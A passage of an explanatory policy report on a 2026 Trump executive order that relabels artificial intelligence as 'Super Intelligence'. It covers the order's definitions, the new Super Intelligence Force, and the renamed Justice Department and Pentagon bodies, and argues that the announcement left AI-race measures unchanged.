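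He also described the technology's effects in terms close to the definition of transformative AI. According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, he told reporters that people were saying the technology was "bigger than the industrial revolution".

Trump's order gave "Super Intelligence" the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so both terms referred to the same systems. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, including a program that recommends films. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to propose a new definition for Congress to enact. The adviser also had to assess whether it should differ from the old one.

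Trump did not wind anything down either. Under the order, agencies need not change earlier regulations, presidential actions or contracts. None of the main AI-race measures refers to the arrival of AGI or superintelligence, so even a sincere declaration would have had no legal effect on them. On the same day, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) listed the administration's policies for winning the race in SI. They included the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI, for which the government had announced more than $5 billion. When he ordered the mission's launch the previous year, Trump justified it by citing "a race for global technology dominance".

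The order created no new body, but Trump and his officials soon set up or renamed several.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Effect on existing work |
|---|---|---|
| October 4 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Adds a body to coordinate federal efforts |
| October 23 | The Marine Corps adopts the new terms | Rules on security and responsible use stay the same |
| November 5 | The Justice Department announces its own Super Intelligence Task Force | Takes over the work of an earlier AI task force |
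| November 13 | The Pentagon's AI office becomes the Super Intelligence Office | Programmes continue "uninterrupted" |

The Justice Department's change is the most relevant to repeal. In January 2026 the attorney general had announced the task force that Trump wanted for suing states over their AI laws. The new task force will incorporate the earlier one's work and coordinate the department's civil lawsuits about SI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). So a measure that Trump had justified by the need to win the race continued, inside a larger organisation, after he announced the new era.

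The head of the Pentagon's AI efforts said the renamed office would use the technology to "ensure decisive military superiority across every domain" (The Vanguard USA, *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). That goal resembles a decisive strategic advantage, but he described it as the office's continuing mission and did not say how much superiority would be enough.

The order is not a fair test of how a government behaves after winning. Nobody in the administration claimed that the contest with China was over, and the new name was largely an attempt to improve AI's image after polls showed that many Americans distrusted it. But the episode does show that a president can easily announce an arrival, and that little follows from the announcement if no law sets out what should happen next.

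The Super Intelligence Force has an openly competitive purpose, which is to coordinate the government's efforts so that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as quoted in Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, reports that Trump put Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it and that its other members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent.

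Clayton explained the urgency by saying that "the risk of not being first is high" (Financial Express, *Who is Jay Clayton?*, 2026). The Force must report within 120 days, by February 1, 2027, on the technology's risks and opportunities and what the government's role should be. Its members could use that report to say what being first would mean and which measures the country could drop once it was first.
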